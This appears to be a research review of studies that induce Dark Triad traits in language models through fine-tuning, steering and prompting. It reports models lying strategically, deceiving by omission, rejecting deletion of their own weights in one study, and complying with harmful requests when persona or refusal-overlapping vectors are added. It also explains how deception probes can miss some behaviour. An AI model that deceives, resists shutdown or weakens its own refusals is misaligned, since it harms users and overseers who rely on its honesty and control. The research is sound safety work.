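Harm endorsement rose by roughly 18 to 32 percentage points. A broken model that chose at random between the two options would endorse harm half the time, so the congruent rates alone could reflect random answering. That is unlikely because the incongruent rates moved away from 50%, and the models still accepted harm more often when it served some purpose. In the model trained on all three traits, the gap between the two kinds of dilemma was 27.6 points, almost the same as the original 27.3.

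These dilemmas are also fairly close to the training. The Machiavellianism answers include a willingness to be unethical in order to succeed, support for euthanasia, and disagreement with the idea that one should act only when sure it is morally right. A model that applied those opinions consistently would endorse more harm. The model still has to generalize from general opinions to particular cases, but both are stated opinions.

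The sender-receiver task showed more lying after dark fine-tuning, unlike in Berg and Lulla's steering experiment.

### Do the models resemble people?

The best match is in affective empathy, which was lower in people with darker scores and fell in the dark models. Almost any unpleasant character would show this pattern, though, so it is only weak evidence for the Dark Triad in particular. The more distinctive matches have problems.

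Machiavellian training made the models more willing to accept harm in general, whereas Machiavellian people were more willing than others to trade harm for a benefit. In the human study, endorsing harm in incongruent dilemmas predicted Machiavellianism, and endorsing it in congruent dilemmas added almost nothing to the prediction. In the models, Machiavellian training raised endorsement of harm more in congruent dilemmas (31.7 points) than in incongruent ones (21.6 points). These results don't fit Lulla and colleagues' claim that Machiavellian models showed the moral flexibility of Machiavellian people.

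For narcissism, the claimed match is that narcissistic models rated their own cognitive empathy higher, as narcissistic people did. The human result comes from the regression with an R² of −.09. The models' result may come straight from the training data, since one of the narcissism answers is strong disagreement with the statement that people are sometimes hard to understand. Training a model to give boastful answers will probably also make it rate its ability to read people more highly.

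Models trained on psychopathy answers differed from psychopathic people in two ways, which casts doubt on the claim that they were alike in having fewer distinctive behaviors. Psychopathy training raised the models' endorsement of harm in congruent dilemmas by 28 points, more than narcissism training did, but no dilemma score helped predict psychopathy in people. The models' self-rated cognitive empathy also rose slightly, whereas the studies pooled by Shukla and Upadhyay found lower cognitive empathy in people high on psychopathy.

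Even a close match between models and people would be hard to interpret, because a model could reproduce the human pattern from descriptions in its training text, which includes novels about psychopaths and a great deal of popular psychology. Showing anything more would require a match on a pattern that isn't common knowledge, and on a measure that predicts something in people.

### A persona or a way of answering?

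Lulla and colleagues conclude that models contain latent dark personas that a little training can activate. On this view, the training changes the model's general character, which affects its behavior everywhere. Alternatively, the models may have learned a rule for questionnaires, something like "choose the answer a bad person would choose". Both explanations predict higher SD3 scores, lower self-rated empathy and more endorsement of harm, but only the first predicts that the model will also behave differently when nobody is asking it for a rating or a verdict.

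Two studies lend some support to the questionnaire explanation. Han and colleagues found that persona prompts changed models' self-ratings but had little effect on their behavior. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that personas shifted eight open models' answers to questionnaires about values and the Big Five in human-like ways, but the shifts did not appear in a second profile based on what the models were likely to generate. Both studies used personas without retraining the models, and fine-tuning could well affect behavior more.

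Training on self-descriptions can also have narrow effects. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), fine-tuning made models better at predicting their own behavior, but only for the kinds of questions and families of items in the training data. Because that training aimed at accurate self-knowledge, which is a different task from adopting a new character, the result doesn't show that the effects were also narrow in Lulla and colleagues' models.

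The similarity of the dark versions may also reflect how models answer questionnaires in general. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models. If most questionnaires partly measure one general tendency in models, training a model hard on answers to any dark questionnaire would move its scores on all of them. This would explain why the choice of trait mattered so little, but a general dark persona would explain it equally well.

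*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) provides the best evidence that declarative training can change more than ratings. Hao and Ho trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to, after removing every statement that expressed a preference, intention or value. One version learned that it was its weights, another that it was the running process, and others that they were the model family, a goal or a set of preferences. Hao and Ho then asked each version to approve or reject a change that would end one of these things.

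The versions trained to identify with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Rejection rates for things a version did not identify with fell in 14 of 20 comparisons. The "weights" versions also approved their own shutdown in 74% of cases when an identical copy would take over, but in 18% when an unrelated system would. They had learned more than how to answer scales in a certain way, because they applied what the statements implied to new decisions.

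These were still decisions in hypothetical scenarios with labeled options, and Hao and Ho used about 9 to 33 times as many examples as Lulla and colleagues. Hao and Ho's results are also specific to the training target, unlike the Dark Triad results. If Lulla and colleagues' models had learned three separate characters, training on psychopathy should have raised psychopathy more than training on Machiavellianism did.

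To find out whether the dark models would act badly, researchers need open-ended replies. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, show what a stronger test looks like. They trained five models to give unsafe answers about one topic, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe free-form answers about cooking, home repairs and other topics. Another model judged the replies, and the researchers threw out any evaluation in which a quarter or more of the replies were incoherent. They also varied the amount and kind of training, which gave them many pairs of rates to compare. The pairs fell close to a line:

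Φ⁻¹(rate on new topic) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on training topic)

Φ⁻¹ stretches out percentages near 0 and 100, and the slope β measures how strongly a change on the training topic carries over to other topics. If α = −1 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions would give them to about 31% of home-repair questions. Excessive flattery, the other trait trained, carried over almost completely, so how far a trait spreads depends on the trait.

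Lulla and colleagues could do the same by comparing SD3 scores with manipulation in ordinary conversations. If SD3 scores rose while manipulation stayed at zero, the models would have learned only how to answer questionnaires. The existing models may be unsuitable for this test, because Lulla and colleagues report that the models were so adapted to short answers that they followed other instructions poorly and were of limited general use. Mixing ordinary conversations with the questionnaire answers during training would make the test fairer, since the models could then still hold a conversation.

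### What the study can show about trait directions

Lulla and colleagues did not measure activations, so their results don't show that training strengthened a Machiavellian direction, a general dark direction or any other direction. A shared direction strengthened by all four training sets would explain the overlap among the dark models, but several separate changes could produce the same questionnaire scores. The cosine between directions can't be calculated from questionnaire answers.

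Six of the seven models are closed, so outside researchers cannot access their activations. The seventh, Llama 3.3 70B, is open, and Berg and Lulla steered the same model. Researchers could give the original, dark and light versions of Llama the same ordinary prompts and check whether "Manipulation and control" and the other two steering features are more active in the dark version and less active in the light one. They could also subtract the original model's activations from those of each dark version. If training on the Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy sets shifted the activations the same way, but training on an unrelated questionnaire did not, that would be decent evidence for a common dark direction.

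The result was hard to predict because Lulla and colleagues trained on the kind of short answers in which Berg and Lulla could find no clear Dark Triad features. The training could still have altered those features, because fine-tuning changes whatever makes the target answer more likely, while a search for features only compares the text as it stands. Or the training could have altered only the last steps, in which the model turns a judgment about a statement into "agree" or "disagree".

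How far unsafe behavior spreads may depend on which layers are trained. When Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the last three layers, unsafe behavior usually carried over less strongly to other topics than when they updated the first three. From medicine to home repairs, for example, the slope was 0.37 instead of 0.63. In the model they steered, adding the vector in the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, so the effect of steering did not decline steadily with depth. So if adding a direction to the original Llama reproduces the dark answers, that direction is a candidate for what the questionnaires changed. Researchers would still have to remove it from the fine-tuned version and see whether the dark answers disappear.

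## Do induced dark traits make a model lie?

The two Dark Triad studies found different effects on lying. When Berg and Lulla amplified dark features in Llama 3.3 70B, it lied no more than before. When Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, including the same Llama, on dark questionnaire answers, the models lied more. The likelier source of the disagreement is the game used to test lying, which failed to measure it in Berg and Lulla's study. Different definitions of lying probably aren't the cause, since both studies used the same kind of game and share an author, Roshni Lulla.

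### The sender-receiver task

Both studies adapted a sender-receiver task from the economist Uri Gneezy. The sender sees what two options would pay each player. The receiver doesn't see the payoffs and picks an option after reading one message from the sender. The amounts in this example are made up:

| Trial | Option | Sender gets | Receiver gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive lie | A | $5 | $15 |
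| | B | $10 | $5 |
| Prosocial honesty | A | $9 | $15 |
| | B | $10 | $5 |

The sender must tell the receiver whether A or B will earn the receiver more. In both trials, the true answer is A. If the receiver trusts the sender and follows the message, a lie in the first trial gains the sender $5 and costs the receiver $10. In the second, honesty costs the sender only $1. Each study used three trials of each type, and in some of the prosocial ones honesty cost the sender nothing.

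A lie pays only if the receiver believes it. *When Less is More* (2025) describes a simpler game about a coin toss, in which the sender gains b if the receiver guesses wrong and loses c if the receiver guesses right. If the receiver believes the sender with probability p, the average advantage of lying over telling the truth is

[pb − (1 − p)c] − [(1 − p)b − pc] = (2p − 1)(b + c)

This is positive only when p is above one half. With a suspicious receiver, the sender does better by telling the truth and letting the receiver reject it. Berg and Lulla avoided this complication by making the receiver trusting.

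### The same answer whatever the payoffs

In Berg and Lulla's game, Llama gave identical answers without steering, with every set of features, with each feature alone, and under the Machiavellian prompt. The prompt result is the most suspicious because the same prompt raised the model's vignette score from 1.38 to 4.83 out of 5, and a character that dark should lie for money at least occasionally. If that prompt didn't change the answers, the game is unlikely to detect the smaller effect of steering.

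Berg and Lulla's own checks suggest that the problem was a fixed preference for option B. When they swapped the order of the two messages, the model's answer changed from "2" to "1", so it was following what the messages recommended. When they swapped the payoffs, its answer stayed the same, so it recommended option B whatever the options paid. In the example above, swapping the payoffs turns "B will earn you more" from a lie into the truth, so a model that always recommends B lies in one version and is honest in the other. This preference is itself a positional bias, which Berg and Lulla say their checks rule out. When they let the model explain its answers, its explanations described one outcome as better for it in trials where both options paid it the same amount.

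The remaining evidence comes from two vignettes about deception, one about letting a colleague take the blame and one about concealing a car's defect from a buyer. Both scored 1.00, the lowest possible score, with and without steering. Unlike the answers in the game, these scores can change. The prompted model averaged 4.83 over 12 vignettes, a total of 58 out of 60, so each deception vignette must have scored at least 3 under the prompt. Steering's failure to raise either score is therefore meaningful, but the evidence is only two questions put to one model.

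### More lies after fine-tuning, but not only where they pay

Fine-tuning changed the models' answers. Of three trials in which lying was advantageous, the original models lied in 1.03 on average, the models trained on all three traits in 1.44, and those trained on narcissism in 1.62. For the prosocial trials, Lulla and colleagues report the number of honest answers, so the number of lies is three minus that figure.

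| Training set | Lies when lying pays | Lies in prosocial trials | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Machiavellianism | 1.43 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Narcissism | 1.62 | 1.19 | 0.43 |
| Psychopathy | 1.53 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| All three | 1.44 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The last column matters because a false answer isn't necessarily strategic. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of runs, it trades and then denies having done so. This looks deceitful, but nothing in the program favors a useful lie. A model shows strategic deception only if it favors the false answer more when misleading someone brings an advantage.

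By this standard, the narcissistic models provide the weakest evidence of strategic lying, although they lied the most. They lied in about 0.6 more trials of each kind than the original models did, so their lying was no more sensitive to the payoffs than before. Random answering would push both columns toward 1.5, and these models moved much of the way there. The models trained on all three traits provide better evidence, because about 80% of their extra lies came in the trials where lying was advantageous.

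The order of the differences also fits the content of the training. At least seven of the 36 Machiavellianism statements are about honesty, and the models learned to disagree strongly that there is no excuse for lying. The combined set contains the same statements. The narcissism set has almost nothing about lying, and its models showed the smallest difference. The models may therefore have applied what they learned about lying directly, which takes less generalization than starting to deceive people after training on boasts and grudges.

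These comparisons are rough. There were only three trials of each kind, and the standard deviations for the dark models' lies ranged from 0.57 to 0.86, so the ranking of the four dark versions could easily be noise. The prosocial trials are also an imperfect control, because lying brought the sender a small gain in some of them.

Lulla and colleagues say the narcissistic models' lying mirrors their results in humans, where lying was a predictor of narcissism. But the regression behind that result predicted narcissism less accurately than guessing the average score for everyone. The regression for Machiavellianism, the trait most closely associated with manipulation, did not retain lying as a predictor.

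### An earlier result from prompting

Both studies build on research into prompts. In *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 short stories in which, for example, someone asks which of two rooms contains an expensive object. The model could point to the right room or the wrong one, and the stories gave it no reason to mislead anyone. In a second condition, the model first had to imagine that its wealth was at stake and other people were its rivals, and to describe how it might maneuver against them, even unethically.

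After this Machiavellian introduction, GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room in 60% of cases instead of 0.4%. In a similar box-labeling task, its deception rate rose from 23% to 91%. ChatGPT's rates on the two tasks rose from 9% to 53% and from 36% to 49%. Both final rates are close to the 50% that random choice would produce, but GPT-4's 91% is far above it.

This is good evidence that a prompt can make a model choose deceptive answers, but weaker evidence that a Machiavellian personality was the cause. Besides a personality, the introduction gave the model rivals and a financial stake, and those alone might lead a model to protect the object. Shkolnikov similarly objects that the model was pursuing an aim the prompt had given it. The comparison also makes the steering study's game look like a worse test, since a Machiavellian prompt greatly changed GPT-4's choices between two options in 2023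 but changed none of Llama's.

### Lying, silence and misleading truths

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's beliefs and that the speaker intends someone else to accept as true. A speaker can also deceive without lying. A car seller who knows that the brakes are failing lies by saying they are fine. The seller could instead deceive the buyer by keeping quiet, or by answering a question about the brakes with the true statement that the car passed last year's inspection. Manipulation is broader still, because flattery or pressure can work on someone who has no false beliefs.

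The claim in the title of Berg and Lulla's paper, *Exploitation Without Deception*, depends on which vignettes they count as deception. Steering made the model much more willing to let a profitable misunderstanding stand, which is deception by silence, but they count that vignette as exploitation. They count taking credit for a team's work as grandiosity, although it gives people a false belief. If these two vignettes are grouped with the two that the paper classes as deception, steering raises the average for the four from 1.50 to 2.40. That increase of 0.90 is larger than the 0.77 increase for all 12 vignettes. In the moral dilemmas, steering also led the model to endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner.

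So steering made the model more accepting of some deception. It is less clear why the blame and car vignettes stayed at 1. Both also involve staying silent, so the difference between lies and silence can't explain it. The seriousness of the harm doesn't explain it well either, since a hidden infection can be as dangerous as a defective car.

A test that counts only false statements can miss most of a model's deception. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a fact, an incentive to deceive and a question about the fact, with no instruction to lie. GPT-4.1 Mini scored the answers from 0 to 100. The average score was 6 for fabrication (saying something false) in scenarios meant to elicit fabrication, and 50 for omission in scenarios meant to elicit omission. GPT-4.1 Mini sometimes penalized answers for leaving out details the user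 didn't need, so 50 is probably too high, but the gap is large.

### Did safety training harden honesty?

Berg and Lulla suggest that steering left deception unchanged because safety training had made the model resistant to lying specifically. Developers do train models to be honest, and the low fabrication score in Luikham's experiment is consistent with this explanation. But the same kind of model lies readily in other settings, so any such resistance must be narrow.

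Ren and colleagues put models in situations with an incentive to say something false, such as writing a press statement, then asked them neutral questions to find out what they believed. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases and Llama 3.1 405B in 28%. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models, including Llama 3.3 70B, in a social deduction game. Each model secretly led one faction, and the other players demanded to know its allegiance. Admitting the truth would probably lose the game. Every model lied at least once. This shows that Llama 3.3 70B will make false statements for an advantage without any steering, but it isn't evidence that the models would lie to a user, because lying is a normal move in such games and some models had only two trials.

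A floor effect could explain part of the result. The four vignettes that changed most under steering all started at 2.00, while the deception vignettes started at 1.00. A model can become somewhat more willing to deceive without its answer changing from "1" to "2". But a starting score of 1.00 doesn't rule out a change, since amplifying "Acting without consequences" alone raised a vignette about ignoring bullying from 1.00 to 2.00. Recording the probability the model assigned to each digit would show whether its answers to the deception vignettes had shifted slightly.

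The steering may also have been too weak, since even the steered model's average vignette score was on the decent side of the scale. Someone slightly more selfish than average might take credit for a colleague's work but still tell a buyer about a defect.

The choice of features is probably a larger part of the explanation. Berg and Lulla found their features by comparing replies in which a manipulative character and a kind one explained their views. The manipulative character said openly that it exploits people, so the replies may have contained little lying for the search to find. DeLeeuw and colleagues had a related problem with Llama 3.3 70B. They tried more than 100 features with labels about deception and could not stop the model from lying about its faction, although changing a banana feature did stop it from mentioning bananas. They describe these results as preliminary.

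Directions derived from deceptive replies are much better at making a model lie. Luikham instructed Llama 3.1 70B to answer either honestly or deceptively, then used the difference in activations to steer it in the scenarios without such instructions. Its fabrication score rose from 6 to 85, and omission rose from 50 to 76. So steering could still induce lying despite safety training, at least in this closely related model. Luikham steered 14 layers, so the steering may have been much stronger than Berg and Lulla's.

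### Does deception have its own direction?

Luikham's steering result is good evidence that a direction can control deception. Subtracting the instructed fabrication direction turned 97% of the model's uninstructed fabrications into honest answers, compared with an average of 35% for random directions. The test covered few fabrications, but the difference is large.

Instructed and uninstructed deception were only partly alike. At the layer where detection worked best, the cosine between their directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. By comparison, *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.76 between vectors for the near-synonyms "deception" and "dishonesty". A classifier that Luikham trained on instructed deception was also poor at distinguishing uninstructed fabrications from omissions and honest answers, and recognized only 16% of the fabrications.

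Some lying directions may have little to do with deceiving anyone. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) derives one from 200 pairs of prompts, such as a request to describe the capital of France but say it is Berlin, paired with a request to describe it factually. The direction separated all 200 pairs in layers 10 to 15, but these were the same pairs used to derive it. The user also requests the false statement in these prompts, so it doesn't mislead them.

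Deception may also overlap with other bad behavior. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had a small Llama model play characters who hide or spin information, such as a gatekeeper and a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. The direction between the two groups helped detect deception in five other datasets. A shared set of directions for deception and sycophancy often helped detectors trained on one dataset work on another. This suggests that deception and sycophancy have something in common, perhaps a general departure from the helpful assistant.

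Unlike these studies, *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) compared deception with dark traits, using separate persona vectors for dishonesty, manipulativeness, Machiavellianism, evil and four other traits. The researchers trained a Qwen model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid. The answers involved no scheming, but the model's activations on neutral questions shifted toward Machiavellianism as well as dishonesty and overconfidence. The model may associate confident falsehoods with a scheming character, or the Machiavellianism vector may partly represent lying, since examples written to portray a Machiavellian probably include lies.

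Across 20 sets of wrong answers, a set's projection onto the Machiavellianism vector correlated at .78 with how badly a model behaved on unrelated questions after training on that set. For the dishonesty vector, the correlation was only .05. Much of this gap came from differences between subjects. The sports answers, for instance, started with unusually low dishonesty projections, although within each subject the projections rose as the answers became more wrong. The correlations show that the vectors differ, but not that lying and Machiavellianism have separate mechanisms.

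A model can, in principle, behave antisocially without lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that deception detectors work only when a model's output conflicts with what it represents as true. A callous model that openly recommends cheating a business partner has no such conflict. No one has yet used a working game to test whether amplifying callousness also makes a model lie.

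### A test that would settle the conflict

Llama 3.3 70B is the obvious model to test because both Dark Triad studies used it. Researchers could compare the original with a steered version, one fine-tuned on dark answers and one fine-tuned on the opposite answers. They would first check, in a separate conversation, that each version can identify which option pays each player more. Berg and Lulla's game might have failed at this step.

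The game should then vary whether the false message gains or costs the sender money, while shuffling the order of the options and messages. Researchers would record the probability of the false message as well as the model's choice, and calculate

strategic lying = P(false message when lying pays) − P(false message when lying costs the sender)

A model that has started answering at random would choose the false message half the time whether or not lying benefits it, and would score 0. A model that lies in 60% of cases when lying benefits it and 10% when it doesn't would score 0.5. In a further condition, the receiver would already know the payoffs, so a lie could achieve nothing. Shkolnikov found that what the receiver knows can affect a model's preference for deceptive answers.

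Finding no change would be informative only if other interventions can raise the score. An openly Machiavellian prompt and a direction derived from deceptive replies, as in Luikham's experiment, should both raise it. Random features of the same strength should not. If the prompt and the deception direction raised strategic lying but the dark features did not, Berg and Lulla would be right that their features do not affect lying. If the version trained on dark answers scored higher than both the original and the version trained on opposite answers, Lulla and colleagues would be right that their training produces strategic lies.

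Testing the hardening explanation would require another model, trained to follow instructions but without honesty training. If the dark features increased lying in that model but not in the released one, honesty training would probably explain the difference. If they increased lying in neither model, the features probably have little to do with lying.

Researchers should also test the models in conversation, because a model that can only choose between two messages can't withhold information or mislead with true statements. A model could try to sell a used car with a known brake defect to a simulated buyer who asks ordinary questions. Judges would count false statements, relevant omissions and misleading truths separately, because a model with induced dark traits might say nothing false about the brakes and still leave the buyer believing that they work.

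## Do dark trait directions make a model comply with harmful requests?

Neither Berg and Lulla nor Lulla and colleagues tested their models on harmful requests. A callous model might be more willing to help a user hurt someone, but their results don't show whether it is.

The closest evidence comes from *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models with 25 personas, four of them dark. It measured the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers unsafely. Describing a dark persona in the prompt raised this rate considerably. When steering was used instead, the result depended mostly on the model. In the one model where steering had a large effect across personas, a kind and diligent persona led to more compliance than any of the dark ones.

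### Dark personas made from Big Five vectors

Li, Yang and colleagues computed one vector for each Big Five trait: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions). They did not extract directions from Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic text. For each trait, they took 200 pairs of sentences, one typical of someone high on the trait and the other of someone low on it. They averaged the differences in activations and scaled the result to a length of 1 to get v̂.

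To steer toward a persona, they combined the vectors for its traits:

h' = h + α(d₁v̂₁ + d₂v̂₂ + …)

Each d is +1 if the persona is high on the trait and −1 if it is low. Moderate traits are left out. The strength α was 1 in the main experiment, and the researchers added the vectors at eight layers.

The dark profiles come from an earlier study of how the Dark Triad relates to the Big Five in people.

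| Persona | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | moderate | low | high | low | low |
| Narcissism | moderate | low | high | low | low |
| Psychopathy | high | low | moderate | low | low |
| All three | high | low | high | low | low |
| Conscientious and agreeable | moderate | high | moderate | high | moderate |

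The translation into Big Five traits gives Machiavellianism and narcissism the same profile, so steering can't distinguish between them. The profiles are also debatable, because the three traits shared only low agreeableness among the students Paulhus and Williams studied, while these personas are all careless and unusually calm as well. The steering results therefore apply to a cold, careless and calm persona, and directions extracted from Dark Triad data might behave differently.

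### Compliance under prompting and steering

The four main models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and two sizes of Qwen3.5. Each received about 380 harmful requests in eight subject areas, either after a short description of the persona or while the researchers steered it. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers. On a sample of 1,500 answers, its verdicts matched the majority verdict of three automated judges 90.5% of the time.

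The table shows harmful-compliance rates in percent, with the prompted rate before the steered one.

| Persona | Llama 8B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 23.5 / 59.8 | 51.3 / 10.8 | 32.0 / 8.3 | 43.3 / 3.8 |
| Narcissism | 35.0 / 59.8 | 39.9 / 10.8 | 41.7 / 8.3 | 47.0 / 3.8 |
| Psychopathy | 27.6 / 66.7 | 53.3 / 10.5 | 38.3 / 10.7 | 48.3 / 3.5 |
| All three | 31.3 / 66.2 | 50.2 / 11.5 | 30.7 / 7.0 | 41.3 / 3.5 |
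| Low conscientiousness only | 41.4 / 29.5 | 42.0 / 9.5 | 35.2 / 7.5 | 47.0 / 4.0 |
| Low agreeableness only | 11.3 / 45.3 | 20.8 / 10.7 | 40.5 / 5.0 | 47.8 / 3.8 |
| Conscientious and agreeable | 3.7 / 81.8 | 12.3 / 11.5 | 7.5 / 23.5 | 6.8 / 1.5 |
| Neutral | 3.3 / 3.8 | 10.7 / – | 2.8 / – | 4.3 / – |

(The neutral persona is moderate on every trait, so there is no vector to add. Llama's 3.8% is effectively its rate without steering.)

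Prompting with a dark persona raised compliance in all four models to about 4–15 times the neutral rate. The 25 personas also ranked similarly across models, with correlations between .71 and .96. This is good evidence that describing a dark character to a model makes it less safe.

The evidence that the character's darkness causes the compliance is weaker. In Llama, a persona that was merely careless complied more often than any of the dark ones, while low agreeableness, the Big Five trait closest to callousness, had a much smaller effect. Every dark profile includes low conscientiousness, and the narcissism prompt describes someone as careless and disorganized before it mentions coldness. Llama may therefore comply mainly because it is playing someone who doesn't bother with rules. In the Qwen models, low agreeableness had at least as large an effect as carelessness.

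A "competitive achiever" persona helps separate the two. It is cold and outgoing but highly organized, and is arguably closer to the popular idea of a Machiavellian than the Machiavellian persona is. Its prompted rates were 4.0% in Llama, 21.7% in Gemma, and 10.0% and 11.7% in the two Qwen models, all far below the rates for the dark personas.

The wording of the prompt also affects compliance. The prompts for Machiavellianism and narcissism describe the same Big Five profile under different names, yet the compliance rate with the narcissism prompt was 11.5 points higher than with the Machiavellianism prompt in Llama and 11.4 points lower in Gemma. When five harmless sample exchanges were added to the prompt, the dark personas' rates fell to between 5% and 17% in Llama and below 10% in Gemma, but stayed above 30% in both Qwen models.

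The "calm authority" persona doesn't fit the pattern. It is conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable, but Gemma complied with 47.8% of requests when given this persona. When prompted with each of those traits separately, Gemma complied with 19.3%, 7.0% and 14.5%, respectively. The idea of authority may have raised the compliance rate, or the persona's published profile may be wrong.

Steering produced very different results. In Llama, the conscientious and agreeable persona complied most often, and its compliance rate rose in all eight subject areas. The dark personas complied 60–67% of the time, close to the average of 61.8% for all 24 steered personas. They weren't unusually compliant even in the area covering ethics and manipulation, where the combined dark persona complied 32% of the time, compared with an average of 31% for all steered personas and 54% for the conscientious and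 agreeable one.

In Gemma, every steered persona scored between 9.5% and 11.7%, about the same as the neutral prompt. Scores also barely changed in the larger Qwen model. In the smaller Qwen model, the competitive achiever scored 44.5% and the conscientious and agreeable persona 23.5%, while the four dark personas scored 10.7% or less.

### Did the kind persona just get a harder push?

A longer steering vector moves the activations further, so personas made from different numbers of traits are not automatically comparable. For n vectors of length 1, the length of their sum is

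√(n + 2 × the sum of the cosines between all pairs)

If the vectors are at right angles, every cosine is 0 and the length is √n. The two-trait conscientious and agreeable persona would then get a push of √2 ≈ 1.41, and the five-trait combined dark persona would get √5 ≈ 2.24, which is about 60% longer. The dark persona nevertheless complied less.

The real vectors are only roughly at right angles. Their average cosine in Llama is 0.09, but the cosine between conscientiousness and agreeableness is 0.44, so their combined vector is longer than it would be at right angles. Subtracting a vector reverses the sign of its cosines with the added vectors. With these corrections, the published cosines give the following lengths.

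| Steered persona (Llama) | Length of push | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| High openness only | 1.00 | 81.0% |
| Psychopathy | 1.67 | 66.7% |
| Conscientious and agreeable | 1.69 | 81.8% |
| Machiavellianism or narcissism | 2.10 | 59.8% |
| All three dark traits | 2.26 | 66.2% |

The length of the push doesn't explain the result. High openness produced nearly the highest rate with the shortest push. Psychopathy and the conscientious and agreeable persona had almost equal pushes, but their rates differed by 15 points. However, the psychopathy figure is identical to that of a "calm manipulator" persona in all four models, even though the two have different published profiles, so the researchers may have used the same vectors for both by mistake.

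The dark personas could have complied less because the steering was too strong. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that increasing the steering strength makes steering toward a concept more effective at first, then less effective as the model's output deteriorates. Li, Yang and colleagues report that the combined dark persona sometimes produced garbled text, especially at high strengths, and that the classifier often marked this text as unsafe because it contained fragments of harmful content. The dark personas' compliance rates could therefore understate or overstate how often they gave useful help with harmful requests.

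Li, Yang and colleagues checked that steering was not just a stronger version of prompting. They had another model rate how strongly Llama expressed three of the personas in answers to 50 everyday prompts. Of the five steering strengths they tried, a strength of 1 matched the prompted personas best overall. They also repeated the safety test at strengths from 0.25 to 2, and the conscientious and agreeable persona complied more than the careless one at every strength. These checks make the surprising result for the kind persona fairly convincing. They are weaker evidence about the dark traits, because the matching included only the combined dark persona and the test at other strengths included none of the four dark personas.

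### Overlap with refusal

Li, Yang and colleagues propose that some trait vectors happen to move activations opposite to the model's refusal direction. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Moving an activation the opposite way makes the later layers process a harmful request more like a harmless one, so the model is less likely to refuse.

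Suppose the toy model's refusal direction is r̂ = (−1, 0, 0). The manipulation vector v = (2, 1, 2) has a cosine of −2/3 with it, so adding v weakens refusal whether or not manipulation has anything to do with answering harmful requests. Researchers can remove the overlap before steering:

v⊥ = v − (v·r̂)r̂ = (2, 1, 2) − (2, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 2)

In Llama, the conscientiousness and agreeableness directions have the most negative cosines with the refusal direction. The table shows each trait's average cosine with the refusal direction across the eight steered layers, and the compliance rates when steering toward and away from the trait.

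| Trait | Cosine with refusal | Steered high | Steered low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.17 | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Agreeableness | −0.16 | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Openness | −0.12 | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Extraversion | −0.06 | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Neuroticism | 0.07 | 8.7% | 62.5% |

The overlap correctly predicts which end of the scale is less safe for every trait except extraversion, where the overlap is smallest. It does much worse at predicting the effect of the dark personas. Adding up the cosines with the appropriate signs gives the total push toward refusal. For Machiavellianism and narcissism, that is

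0.17 − 0.06 + 0.16 − 0.07 = 0.20

The total is 0.14 for psychopathy and 0.08 for all three traits together, compared with −0.33 for the conscientious and agreeable persona. The dark personas' compliance rose from 3.8% to 60% or more, although their positive totals imply that they should have refused slightly more often than the unsteered model. The overlap can help explain why the conscientious and agreeable persona was worse than the dark ones, but not why the dark ones were unsafe.

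The explanation also does not carry over well to other models. Li, Yang and colleagues repeated the refusal analysis only in the smaller Qwen model, where all five cosines had the same signs as in Llama. But steering that model toward conscientiousness gave 3.5% compliance and steering it away gave 7.5%, the reverse of the pattern in Llama. The researchers describe the explanation as specific to Llama.

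In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found a more general link between a vector's overlap with refusal and its effect on compliance. They steered six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and opposition to LGBTQ rights. When harmful requests were plainly worded, more overlap went with less compliance in every model, with correlations between −.78 and −.96. With one type of prompt designed to weaken refusals, the correlation was about as strong in five models but absent in the smallest.

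None of the nine traits was a Dark Triad trait, but the results are another reason not to predict a vector's effect from its name. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights generally made the models safer on this test because it happened to point toward refusal. It also made a Qwen model refuse more harmless requests.

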